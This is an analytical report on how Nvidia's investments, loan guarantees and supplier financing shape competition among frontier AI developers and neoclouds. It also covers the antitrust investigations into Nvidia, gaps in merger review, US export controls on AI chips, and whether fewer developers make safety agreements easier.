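Sellers of expensive equipment have long helped customers pay for it. Nvidia does this in ordinary ways too, such as giving some customers with good credit ratings 90 days to a year to pay for large orders. Supporters of the larger deals argue that these deals extend the same practice and that real demand supports them. Kress said in August that Nvidia's returns from investing in its partners would be excellent and that "our risk is limited". She also called Nvidia's platform "fungible and durable", meaning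 that another customer could use the chips if a partner changed its plans.

The best evidence for this view is that buyers outside the circle are purchasing a lot of tokens. Anthropic earned $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from businesses that Nvidia doesn't finance. Chip rents also rose for most of the year. If financing had led customers to install chips that nobody needed, they would have stood idle and rents would have fallen, as happened with telephone network capacity after 2000.

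The argument is weaker for OpenAI, which accounts for most of Nvidia's guarantees. In 2025 its costs were more than twice its revenue. The company has grown quickly since and may already have made a profit in one quarter, but the Ohio leases will run for 20 years and none has started. Current demand for tokens is weak evidence of whether OpenAI will be able to pay its rent in 2040.

Kress's point about reusing chips is also more convincing if one customer fails than if many do. In late 2026, another company would gladly have taken over CoreWeave's chips. If demand for AI fell everywhere, few other companies would want the chips, and Nvidia would have to rent back unsold capacity just as that capacity lost its value.

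Nvidia's reported profits also depend on the value of its shares in other companies. In the first half of its fiscal year, it recorded $23.7 billion of gains on these shares, about a sixth of its profit before tax. Some of those gains came from the rising value of companies that buy its chips. When investors expect AI to grow, both Nvidia's sales and the value of these customers rise, and both would fall if investors became less optimistic.

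## How supplier financing affects who can build frontier models

In April 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel that he had assumed Anthropic could raise what it needed from venture capital funds. Anthropic instead had to get the money from Google and Amazon, and used their chips in return. Huang called this his "miss" and said he would not make the same mistake again.

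### Did the chips follow the money?

| Date | Investor in Anthropic | Amount | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Google | About $300 million | Anthropic chooses Google's cloud, including TPUs |
| September 2023 | Amazon | Up to $4 billion | Anthropic agrees to train future models on Trainium |
| October 2023 | Google | Up to $2 billion | Anthropic adopts a newer TPU in November |
| November 2024 | Amazon | Another $4 billion | Amazon becomes its main training partner |
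| October 2025 | None announced | | Anthropic orders up to a million TPUs |
| November 2025 | Nvidia and Microsoft | Up to $15 billion | Anthropic plans up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems |
| April 2026 | Google and Amazon | Up to $65 billion | Anthropic orders several gigawatts of TPUs and Trainium |

The timing of the early deals supports Huang's account. In 2023 and 2024, AI developers agreed to use investors' chips at the same time as they took those investors' money, and venture funds offered far less. For example, Anthropic's May 2023 round, led by the venture fund Spark Capital, raised $450 million.

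Huang's doubt that Nvidia could have made the investment is less convincing. Nvidia earned more than $6 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2023, and in August it set aside another $25 billion to buy back its shares. Amazon's first payment to Anthropic, a month later, was $1.25 billion. Nvidia had also just joined a $1.3 billion round for another developer, Inflection AI. Nvidia had the money, but Huang conceded that large outside investments weren't in its "sensibility" at the time. Google and Amazon could also offer a working cloud to spend the money on, which Nvidia couldn't.

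The later orders fit his account less well. A month after raising $13 billion, mostly from financial investors, Anthropic ordered up to a million TPUs, though it could have bought chips from anyone with that money. It ordered more TPUs in April, even though Nvidia had invested in it the previous November. Early funding probably explains why Anthropic learned to use TPUs and Trainium. Once it had the software and the engineers, price and availability were enough reason to keep using them.

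Friedman argues in *Jensen Huang on Anthropic, OpenAI, China, and demand for inference tokens* that frontier developers choose chips based on who supplies the capital rather than whose chips cost least to run, and that the chip seller is in effect their lender of last resort. But he also calls Anthropic's defection from Nvidia the only meaningful one so far, so the argument rests largely on one case.

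### How financing can widen the field

A chip supplier can afford to fund a developer that other investors would refuse, because it also profits from selling the chips. Suppose a start-up needs $1 billion for chips and has a 20% chance of success, which would make the investor's shares worth $4 billion. An ordinary investor would expect to get back only $800 million, so it declines. Nvidia would expect the same $800 million plus $750 million of gross profit on the chips, so it would invest.

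Supplier financing works only if Nvidia could not have sold the same chips to someone else, so it should help newcomers most when chips are plentiful.

Nvidia has also helped smaller companies indirectly. *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an offer of credit support and revenue sharing to AI clouds, meant to open Nvidia's chips to start-ups that could not previously afford them. Tunguz (2026) calculates that Nvidia's customers also took longer to pay, an average of 60 days in the July quarter, up from 45. On revenue of $96 billion, the 15 extra days amount to about $16 billion of additional credit.

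Some of the largest supplier support goes only to companies that can already raise money. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data centre takes effect only once the financing, land, power and purchase of computing are under way. A developer that no bank will lend to would not meet those conditions.

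### How it can narrow the field

A subsidised newcomer may replace a developer that gets no help. In the entry model described earlier, with M at $800 billion, the market supports three developers that each spend $50 billion a year on training. If a supplier pays for a fourth, competition cuts each developer's annual profit before training costs to $32 billion. The original three each fall $18 billion a year short of covering their training costs, and if one of them leaves, three developers remain.

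Keeping all four developers would cost the supplier $18 billion a year for each, or $72 billion in total. The subsidy would be temporary if the market were growing fast enough. Once the market, M, reached $1,250 billion, 56% more than before, four developers could pay for their own training, provided the cost of training had not risen.

Financing can also tie a developer to one chip, as the Ohio guarantee does for OpenAI's campus there. As a rough estimate from the figures in earlier sections, a guarantee that cuts a developer's interest rate from 15% to 8% would save about 36% on a building that rents for $2 billion per gigawatt a year, or $0.7 billion. Based on Huang's margin figures, a custom chip as good as Nvidia's would save about 9% of a data centre's yearly cost, or nearly $0.8 billion per gigawatt. If such a chip were available, a developer tied to Nvidia's would give up about as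 much as it gained from the guarantee. The deal would still be worthwhile if the developer couldn't build without the guarantee.

A supplier that owns part of a developer might also want to protect it from competition. Nvidia's stakes are probably too small for this to matter much. If Nvidia owned 3% of every developer and a price war cost them $10 billion in total profit, Nvidia's share of the loss would be $300 million. It could recover that by selling an extra $400 million of chips. Since cheaper tokens tend to increase demand for chips, Nvidia would probably gain from the price war.

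### Picking winners or paying for rivals

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia goes out of its way not to pick winners, so when it invests in one developer it invests in all of them. One reason he gave was that Nvidia itself began as one of about 60 3D graphics companies, with a design that turned out to be wrong, and anyone predicting which would survive would have ranked it last.

Dylan Patel told Sequoia that Huang wants a "multipolar world" because a few powerful developers and hyperscalers could do without Nvidia. Patel said Huang has invested in new developers, and urged others to do the same, even where the investment may not make sense by itself. He compared this to throwing bait into the water and seeing which fish survive. Patel thinks Huang likes Chinese developers for the same reason, since their open-weight models give customers an alternative to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

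The economic logic is sound. Chips and models are complements, meaning customers need both, so competition among sellers of one lets the seller of the other charge more, as in the earlier example with many identical models and one kind of chip.

A developer also has more reason to replace Nvidia's chips with its own when there are fewer developers. Suppose a custom chip costs $2 billion a year to develop and saves 9% of a developer's computing costs. It pays for itself only if the developer spends more than about $22 billion a year on computing. If three developers split $100 billion of annual spending equally, each would save $3 billion a year, enough to justify designing its own chip. If ten split it, each would save only $0.9 billion and would do better to keep buying from Nvidia.

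Small developers can also rent or buy chips that Google or Amazon has already paid to develop, so Nvidia needs strong neoclouds as well as many developers. Dylan Patel similarly said that Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium would be weaker in five years if companies like CoreWeave and Crusoe survived.

His account doesn't contradict Huang's, because a supplier that wants many customers doesn't need to guess which of them will win. But neither account fully explains why so much of the money went to the leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic. Huang had offered a simpler reason in November 2025, when he defended the investments as a way to ensure that Nvidia's chips ran all the top models (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia seems to have used most of the money to defend its position with its largest customers and the rest to encourage their competitors. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) reports a record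 129 venture deals, which is better evidence for the second aim than for the first.

### What the newer developers have achieved

| Developer | Nvidia's investment | Known computing |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | June 2023 | 22,000 H100s planned |
| Mistral, a French developer | By 2024 | 18,000 Blackwell chips planned for the first phase of its own cloud |
| xAI | December 2024 and later | More than 220,000 Nvidia chips in Colossus 1 |
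| Reflection AI, which aims to build open-weight models | October 2025, in a $2 billion round | No reliable total |
| Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief | 2025 and 2026 | At least 1 gigawatt of Vera Rubin, due from early 2027 |
| Safe Superintelligence, led by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever | 2025 and July 2026 | Ten times its earlier amount within 12 months |

Only xAI clearly reached the frontier. It got there in the summer of 2024, months before Nvidia joined its funding round that December. Inflection had dropped out by then.

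The others had not become leading developers by mid-2026, and none of them was among Dylan Patel's candidates for third place in August. Everyone outside the four largest frontier developers and the open-weight models received only about 2% of July's spending on Vercel's gateway. But it is too early to judge the newest investments, because much of the computing they pay for has yet to arrive.

Thinking Machines, a newcomer, has far too little revenue to pay for computing on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Dylan Patel was impressed that Tinker, its service for customising models, reached a few hundred million dollars of annualised revenue in less than about six months. But renting a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems costs $12.5 billion to $16 billion a year, so this revenue would cover only a few percent of the rent. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have at least five times that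 much computing by the end of 2026.

*Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) points out that Safe Superintelligence has no product. Axios reported that Nvidia said it had gained "rare access" to the company's secret research before investing. Such access may help Nvidia judge new developers better than a bank could. It could also make developers uneasy, because Nvidia invests in their competitors and trains its own models.

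Those models, called Nemotron, are another way to make the market for models more competitive. Nvidia releases them as open-weight models and can design them to suit its own chips. Like Meta with Llama, Nvidia does not need the models to be profitable. But in late 2026 the best open-weight models came from China, so Nemotron had not added another developer at the frontier.

Free models may also hurt some of the developers Nvidia funds. A start-up that hopes to sell tokens from its own model would find it harder to recover its training costs if Nvidia gave away one that was nearly as good. But a company like Thinking Machines, which earns money by helping customers adapt open-weight models, would benefit. Nemotron could therefore increase the number of companies that build on models while reducing the number that can afford to train them from scratch.

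### Whether funded developers still buy from others

Taking Nvidia's money has not stopped the largest developers from using other chips. Two weeks after OpenAI and Nvidia announced their $100 billion letter of intent in September 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. It announced its own chip with Broadcom a week later and a deal with Cerebras in January 2026. Nvidia still invested in OpenAI in February 2026.

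The Ohio promise covers one campus rather than all of OpenAI. Its 4.25 gigawatts are about 13 to 15% of the 29 to 33 gigawatts in OpenAI's various plans. If Nvidia also backs the other 3.8 gigawatts on the site, the share would rise to about a quarter.

Alternatives to Nvidia may not stay independent of it. In December 2026 Nvidia and Cerebras announced a multiyear collaboration to split inference between their chips. If customers use Cerebras's processors mainly alongside Nvidia's, buying more from Cerebras will do little to reduce OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia.

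OpenAI and Anthropic can insist on this freedom because several suppliers want their business. Newcomers have less bargaining power, though some have attracted investment from more than one supplier. Nvidia and AMD both invested in Thinking Machines in 2025. That year, Nvidia and Google's parent company were both shareholders in Safe Superintelligence, which was using mostly Google's TPUs for its research. Safe Superintelligence has now agreed to work with Nvidia on current and future computing systems. If it moves most of its research to Nvidia's chips, it will be another case of a developer adopting an investor's chips, this time in place of Google's.

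### If the suppliers stop lending

Nvidia became more cautious in late 2026. In November it announced that Huang had resigned with immediate effect. He had already begun to pull back, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Dina cites. Two people told Reuters that Colette Kress, his interim successor, had pushed back against his AI investments (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026)).

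Kress said on the November earnings call that other sources of capital were emerging and that Nvidia was examining new investments and guarantees more strictly. TMTPost's *英伟达临时CEO：未来投资AI供应链将更“审慎”和“严谨”* adds that customers without an investment-grade credit rating must first find buyers for the computing. It says this group includes the listed neoclouds and every private company.

The new rule makes losses less likely, but it may favour the largest developers. A neocloud that needs a firm contract before it can get help will look for the tenant most likely to pay, which will often be a company like Anthropic rather than a start-up with no product and little revenue.

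If Nvidia stopped investing entirely, neoclouds would be affected first. Parekh explains that Nvidia's share purchases help them pay for the part of a project that lenders won't fund. If lenders cover 80% of the cost, withdrawing $1 billion of Nvidia's money could cancel $5 billion of spending. Private capital was already getting expensive in October, when the yield on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%.

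If suppliers stopped financing frontier developers, OpenAI would be hurt most. Amazon and Nvidia supplied $80 billion of the $110 billion it raised in February 2026, and the Ohio data centre depends on Nvidia's guarantee. OpenAI could probably still raise money from others, but it might have to build more slowly. Anthropic could rely on its reserves for some time, and Google, Meta and SpaceX could rely on their other businesses.

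The number of frontier developers therefore probably wouldn't fall immediately if Nvidia alone stopped investing. Companies trying to join them would be affected more, because they could lose access to computing before they had a product to sell. If Google and Amazon kept investing, some of these companies might turn to TPUs and Trainium, and Nvidia would repeat the mistake Huang regretted.

A fall in demand for AI would be more dangerous, because suppliers, banks and shareholders would all have reason to stop funding developers at the same time. In the entry model, four developers stay in business if a supplier stops paying after M has reached $1,250 billion, but at least one of them has to leave if M is still $800 billion when the payments stop.

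### Evidence that would separate the two effects

The number of start-ups that suppliers have funded is weak evidence that supplier financing adds developers, since some of them would have raised the money anyway. Venture investors led $2 billion rounds for both Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence in 2025. Firmus is a more likely example of a company that only a supplier would fund, but it is a neocloud rather than a developer.

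Nvidia's new caution may help test whether its financing spread computing more widely. The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* identifies two neoclouds whose plans depended on Nvidia's continued support after Huang left. If companies like these replace Nvidia's money at a similar cost, its financing was not keeping them in the market. If they fail and OpenAI and Anthropic take over the chips they would have bought, the financing was helping to spread computing.

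Contracts would show how strongly Nvidia's money ties developers to it. The most useful details would be how much of its computing each developer has promised exclusively to Nvidia, and whether companies that Nvidia funds get scarce chips sooner than similar companies that it doesn't. If a developer switched to TPUs soon after Nvidia's support ended, that would suggest the money had kept it with Nvidia, rather than the quality of the chips. If it stayed and paid full price, the chips were probably the better choice all along, or switching had become too expensive.

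## What governments have done, and what chip concentration means for oversight

Outsiders mostly have to guess what is in Nvidia's contracts, but competition authorities can order the company to hand them over. Several authorities have investigated Nvidia or the cloud companies that fund AI developers.

| Authority | Subject | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's deals, stakes and sales terms | Still open in autumn 2026 |
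| US Justice Department | The Groq licence and the purchase of Hugging Face | Inquiries reported in September and October 2026 |
| France | Nvidia's conduct | Close to finished in July 2026 |
| European Commission | Possible bundling of chips and networking | Questions to the industry in December 2024 |
| China | Promises Nvidia made when it bought Mellanox | Preliminary finding of a violation in September 2025 |
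| United Kingdom | Cloud companies' deals with AI developers | Closed without action by March 2025 |

### The investigations of Nvidia

The Justice Department's main investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that it covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that officials suspected Nvidia of penalising customers who also bought other companies' chips. Hess (2026) reported in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* that the investigation was continuing in late October 2026.

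On 6 December Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Jensen Huang (Stanciuc, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*). The board had restored Huang as chief executive on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Shares Rise More Than 5.5%*). Blanche was answering a question about crimes, mainly related to export controls. Antitrust cases about a company's sales terms are usually civil, so his answer doesn't settle them.

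French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023. In a 2024 study, the French competition authority warned that the AI industry depended on CUDA and raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. In July 2026 the authority's head of investigations said "we are nearing the end" but gave no date for a ruling, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*.

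French law limits a fine to 10% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue. Nvidia took in $294 billion in the first three quarters of its current fiscal year, and a fine of 10% of that, about $29 billion, would cost it only about a month of gross profit. An order to change how Nvidia sells chips could matter more.

In December 2024, the European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for sharing chips among jobs. It found that Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs but that this deal would not harm competition. Reuters reported the same month that the Commission was asking Nvidia's customers and rivals whether the company bundled its chips with networking equipment. Such questions are an early step and don't amount to a formal case.

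China's case also involves networking. When Nvidia bought the network equipment maker Mellanox in 2020, China's market regulator made it promise not to force customers to buy the two companies' products together, and to keep supplying China on fair terms. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law. It gave few details. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, so it may have been partly a bargaining move. American export controls had also made it illegal for Nvidia to sell its best chips to China.

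### What a regulator has to show

A 75% gross margin is legal, and so is a monopoly that a company won by making a better product. A regulator has to show that Nvidia has lasting power in a particular market and used it to shut out rivals. Much depends on how the regulator defines that market, because Nvidia's share is lower if the market includes, for example, the TPUs that Google makes for its own use.

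Bundling can shut out a rival even when customers don't have to buy the bundle. Suppose Nvidia charges $110 for a chip alone and $112 for the chip with networking equipment that costs any company $8 to make. A customer who needs the chip pays only $2 more for the equipment, so a rival would lose $6 on each sale if it matched that price. Some American courts judge bundled discounts by comparing the added price with the cost in this way. Nvidia could reply that its chips and networking work better as a single system, which is partly true of a rack that links 72 chips.

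Exclusive contracts are illegal only if they close enough of the market to rivals. American courts have usually looked for about 40% of the market, though less may be enough against a monopolist. OpenAI's Ohio data centre must use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively, but it will have only 4.25 gigawatts of capacity and take several years to build. Dylan Patel's figures imply that the world will add about 50 gigawatts in 2027, and the Ohio data centre would be less than 9% of that. A regulator would need to find many similar contracts to show that enough of the market was closed.

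Nvidia's AI Compute Partnership offered cloud companies credit support in return for a share of revenue. The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026) reports that Nvidia told some of these companies they could rent chips only to approved customers, and that it preferred several small AI companies to one large buyer. Some cloud companies objected, and Nvidia employees worried about antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia paused some deals less than two months after launching the programme, though it said the business model was still in place.

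This restriction would be hard for a regulator to judge. It took a decision away from cloud providers, but it could have given small developers computing power that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic.

To challenge an investment, a regulator must show that it is likely to reduce competition, for instance by discouraging a developer from buying rival chips. The evidence for this is weak in OpenAI's case, because the company ordered chips from AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras within months of its first agreement with Nvidia.

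### Deals that escape merger review

Merger law mostly applies when one company gains control of another, and many AI deals don't give the buyer that control. The United Kingdom has a lower threshold than most countries, because its Competition and Markets Authority can review a deal that gives the buyer only "material influence" over the other company's policy. The authority looked at five deals with AI developers, and none reached an in-depth investigation.

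| Deal | Why the review ended |
|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, May 2024 | Microsoft's small stake gave it no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection, September 2024 | The deal counted as a merger but was unlikely to harm competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic, November 2024 | Google had no material influence |
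| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | Microsoft had influence from 2019 but had not since gained control |

In the United States, companies must report large purchases of voting shares before completing them. Amazon made its early investments in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that don't count as voting shares unless they are converted into them. An exclusive licence can count as the purchase of an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally doesn't, because the owner can still license the technology to others. Officials can challenge an unreported deal later, but by then the companies may be hard to separate.

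The Federal Trade Commission studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers without bringing a case. In January 2025 its staff reported on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The deals gave the cloud companies rights to some revenue, to consultation on certain decisions and, in some cases, to a degree of exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus also warned investors that the cloud companies could gain sensitive information.

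The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal as a non-exclusive licence and a round of hiring to avoid review. Enforcers would have to argue that the deal worked as a merger although it was not one on paper (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). They could seek fines but are unlikely to undo the deal. The British decision on Inflection gives them some support, because the authority treated a similar combination of a licence and a hired team as a merger. But the authority was applying British law, and it still cleared the deal.

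The Hugging Face deal is legally simpler because Nvidia is buying the whole company. Stan reports that officials are asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Officials could ask Nvidia to make a binding commitment to Huang's promise to keep the platform open to every chip. That would stop Nvidia from banning rivals' products outright, but perhaps not from gaining the smaller advantages described earlier.

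### Chips as a point of control

Governments can control chips more easily than models, because anyone can copy a model's parameters across a border. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that computing is unusually easy to regulate because large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips or withhold them, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

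The United States has used the concentration of chipmaking to its advantage since October 2022, when it began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Its rules also cover many foreign chips made with American technology, so they apply to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. If factories in 20 countries could make equally good chips without that technology, the United States would need those countries' governments to adopt the same rules.

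Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

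Even with one main seller, officials may not know where the chips end up. Blanche said that brokers had lied and falsified records to get servers into China. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed International, among others, over chips that may have gone there. Stanciuc cites company records showing $13.3 billion of deals for Nvidia hardware. Servers cost about $21 billion per gigawatt, so that amount would buy roughly 630 megawatts, as much as three to six leading Chinese developers have. The records do not establish that any of the hardware reached China.

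In early December 2026 Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026). One proposal from 2025, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Another, the GAIN AI Act, would have made sellers offer scarce chips to American buyers before Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of the previous year's defence bill. Both requirements are easier to enforce when a few companies sell most of the chips.

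### If many companies made good enough inference chips

Stratechery argues that AI agents can use slower chips and cheaper memory. If so, older factories, including some in China, could make the chips, and this kind of control would give the United States little say over who runs an open-weight model. DeepSeek's use of Huawei's chips for live traffic is an early example.

Training would remain easier to control because it needs tens of thousands of good chips working together. But reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so a developer could do part of its training on slower chips at several sites. Controls on the best chips would still slow such a developer, but less than they do now.

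More chip designers would not necessarily weaken US control over the supply of advanced chips, because most designers, like Nvidia, depend on TSMC and the same few memory makers. If rivals such as Google and AMD took half of Nvidia's sales, Nvidia would lose much of its market power, but the United States could still restrict supply. It would lose that ability only if competitive factories and memory makers appeared beyond the reach of its rules.

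### Few developers or many

A small group of developers should find it easier than a large one to agree on safety limits. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers jointly limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). If each developer had an independent 95% chance of keeping such an agreement, the chance that all of them would keep it would be 86% for three developers and 60% for ten.

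*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, gives another reason to prefer fewer developers. In its mathematical model, teams can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and adding teams can increase the danger. The danger also grows when teams know more about one another's progress. This complicates OpenAI's proposal, because developers would have to share this information to check that everyone was complying.

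The limits would also have to cover developers outside the leading group. If three leaders stopped, the open-weight developers close behind could soon pass them. Export controls that slowed those followers would let an agreement last longer.

Rival AI developers that agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. AI developers could argue that their agreement is different, but a limit set by law would carry less legal risk for them than a private one. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

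The main argument for having more developers is that power would be less concentrated. Amodei, who expects three or four leading developers, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making important decisions about AI. If one of three developers abused its position, customers would have few alternatives. A flaw in one widely used model could also affect much of the economy at once.

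A small group of developers is easier for a government to supervise, but it may also influence that government more easily. The same concern applies to chip suppliers. After Huang resigned, senior Democrats on two congressional committees began investigating the Trump administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Having few developers is therefore safest when the officials who supervise them are independent and can inspect their work. Having more developers would spread power more widely, but much less so if they all depended on the same chip supplier or cloud company.

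### Where competition and control conflict

Most of the competition cases against Nvidia would not weaken export controls. An order to stop bundling, for example, would mainly help companies such as AMD and Google, which must follow the same American export rules. Officials would have more sellers to watch, but still only a handful.

The two aims conflict more over China. Export controls on Nvidia's best chips leave more Chinese customers for Huawei, which can use the income to improve its own chips. If Huawei exported good chips in large numbers, Nvidia would face more competition and the United States would lose some of its control. Until then, the controls may reduce competition between models by limiting the chips available to Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight alternatives to expensive American models.

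Another conflict is over who gets to know how the chips are used. If Nvidia approved every cloud company's customers, it could help officials identify who was using its chips, but it could also decide which AI developers got to grow. Governments could instead require cloud companies to report their customers directly to officials, which would keep the information from Nvidia but burden small cloud companies most. A $2 million compliance team would cost 2% of annual revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue, but 0.02% for one with $10 billion.
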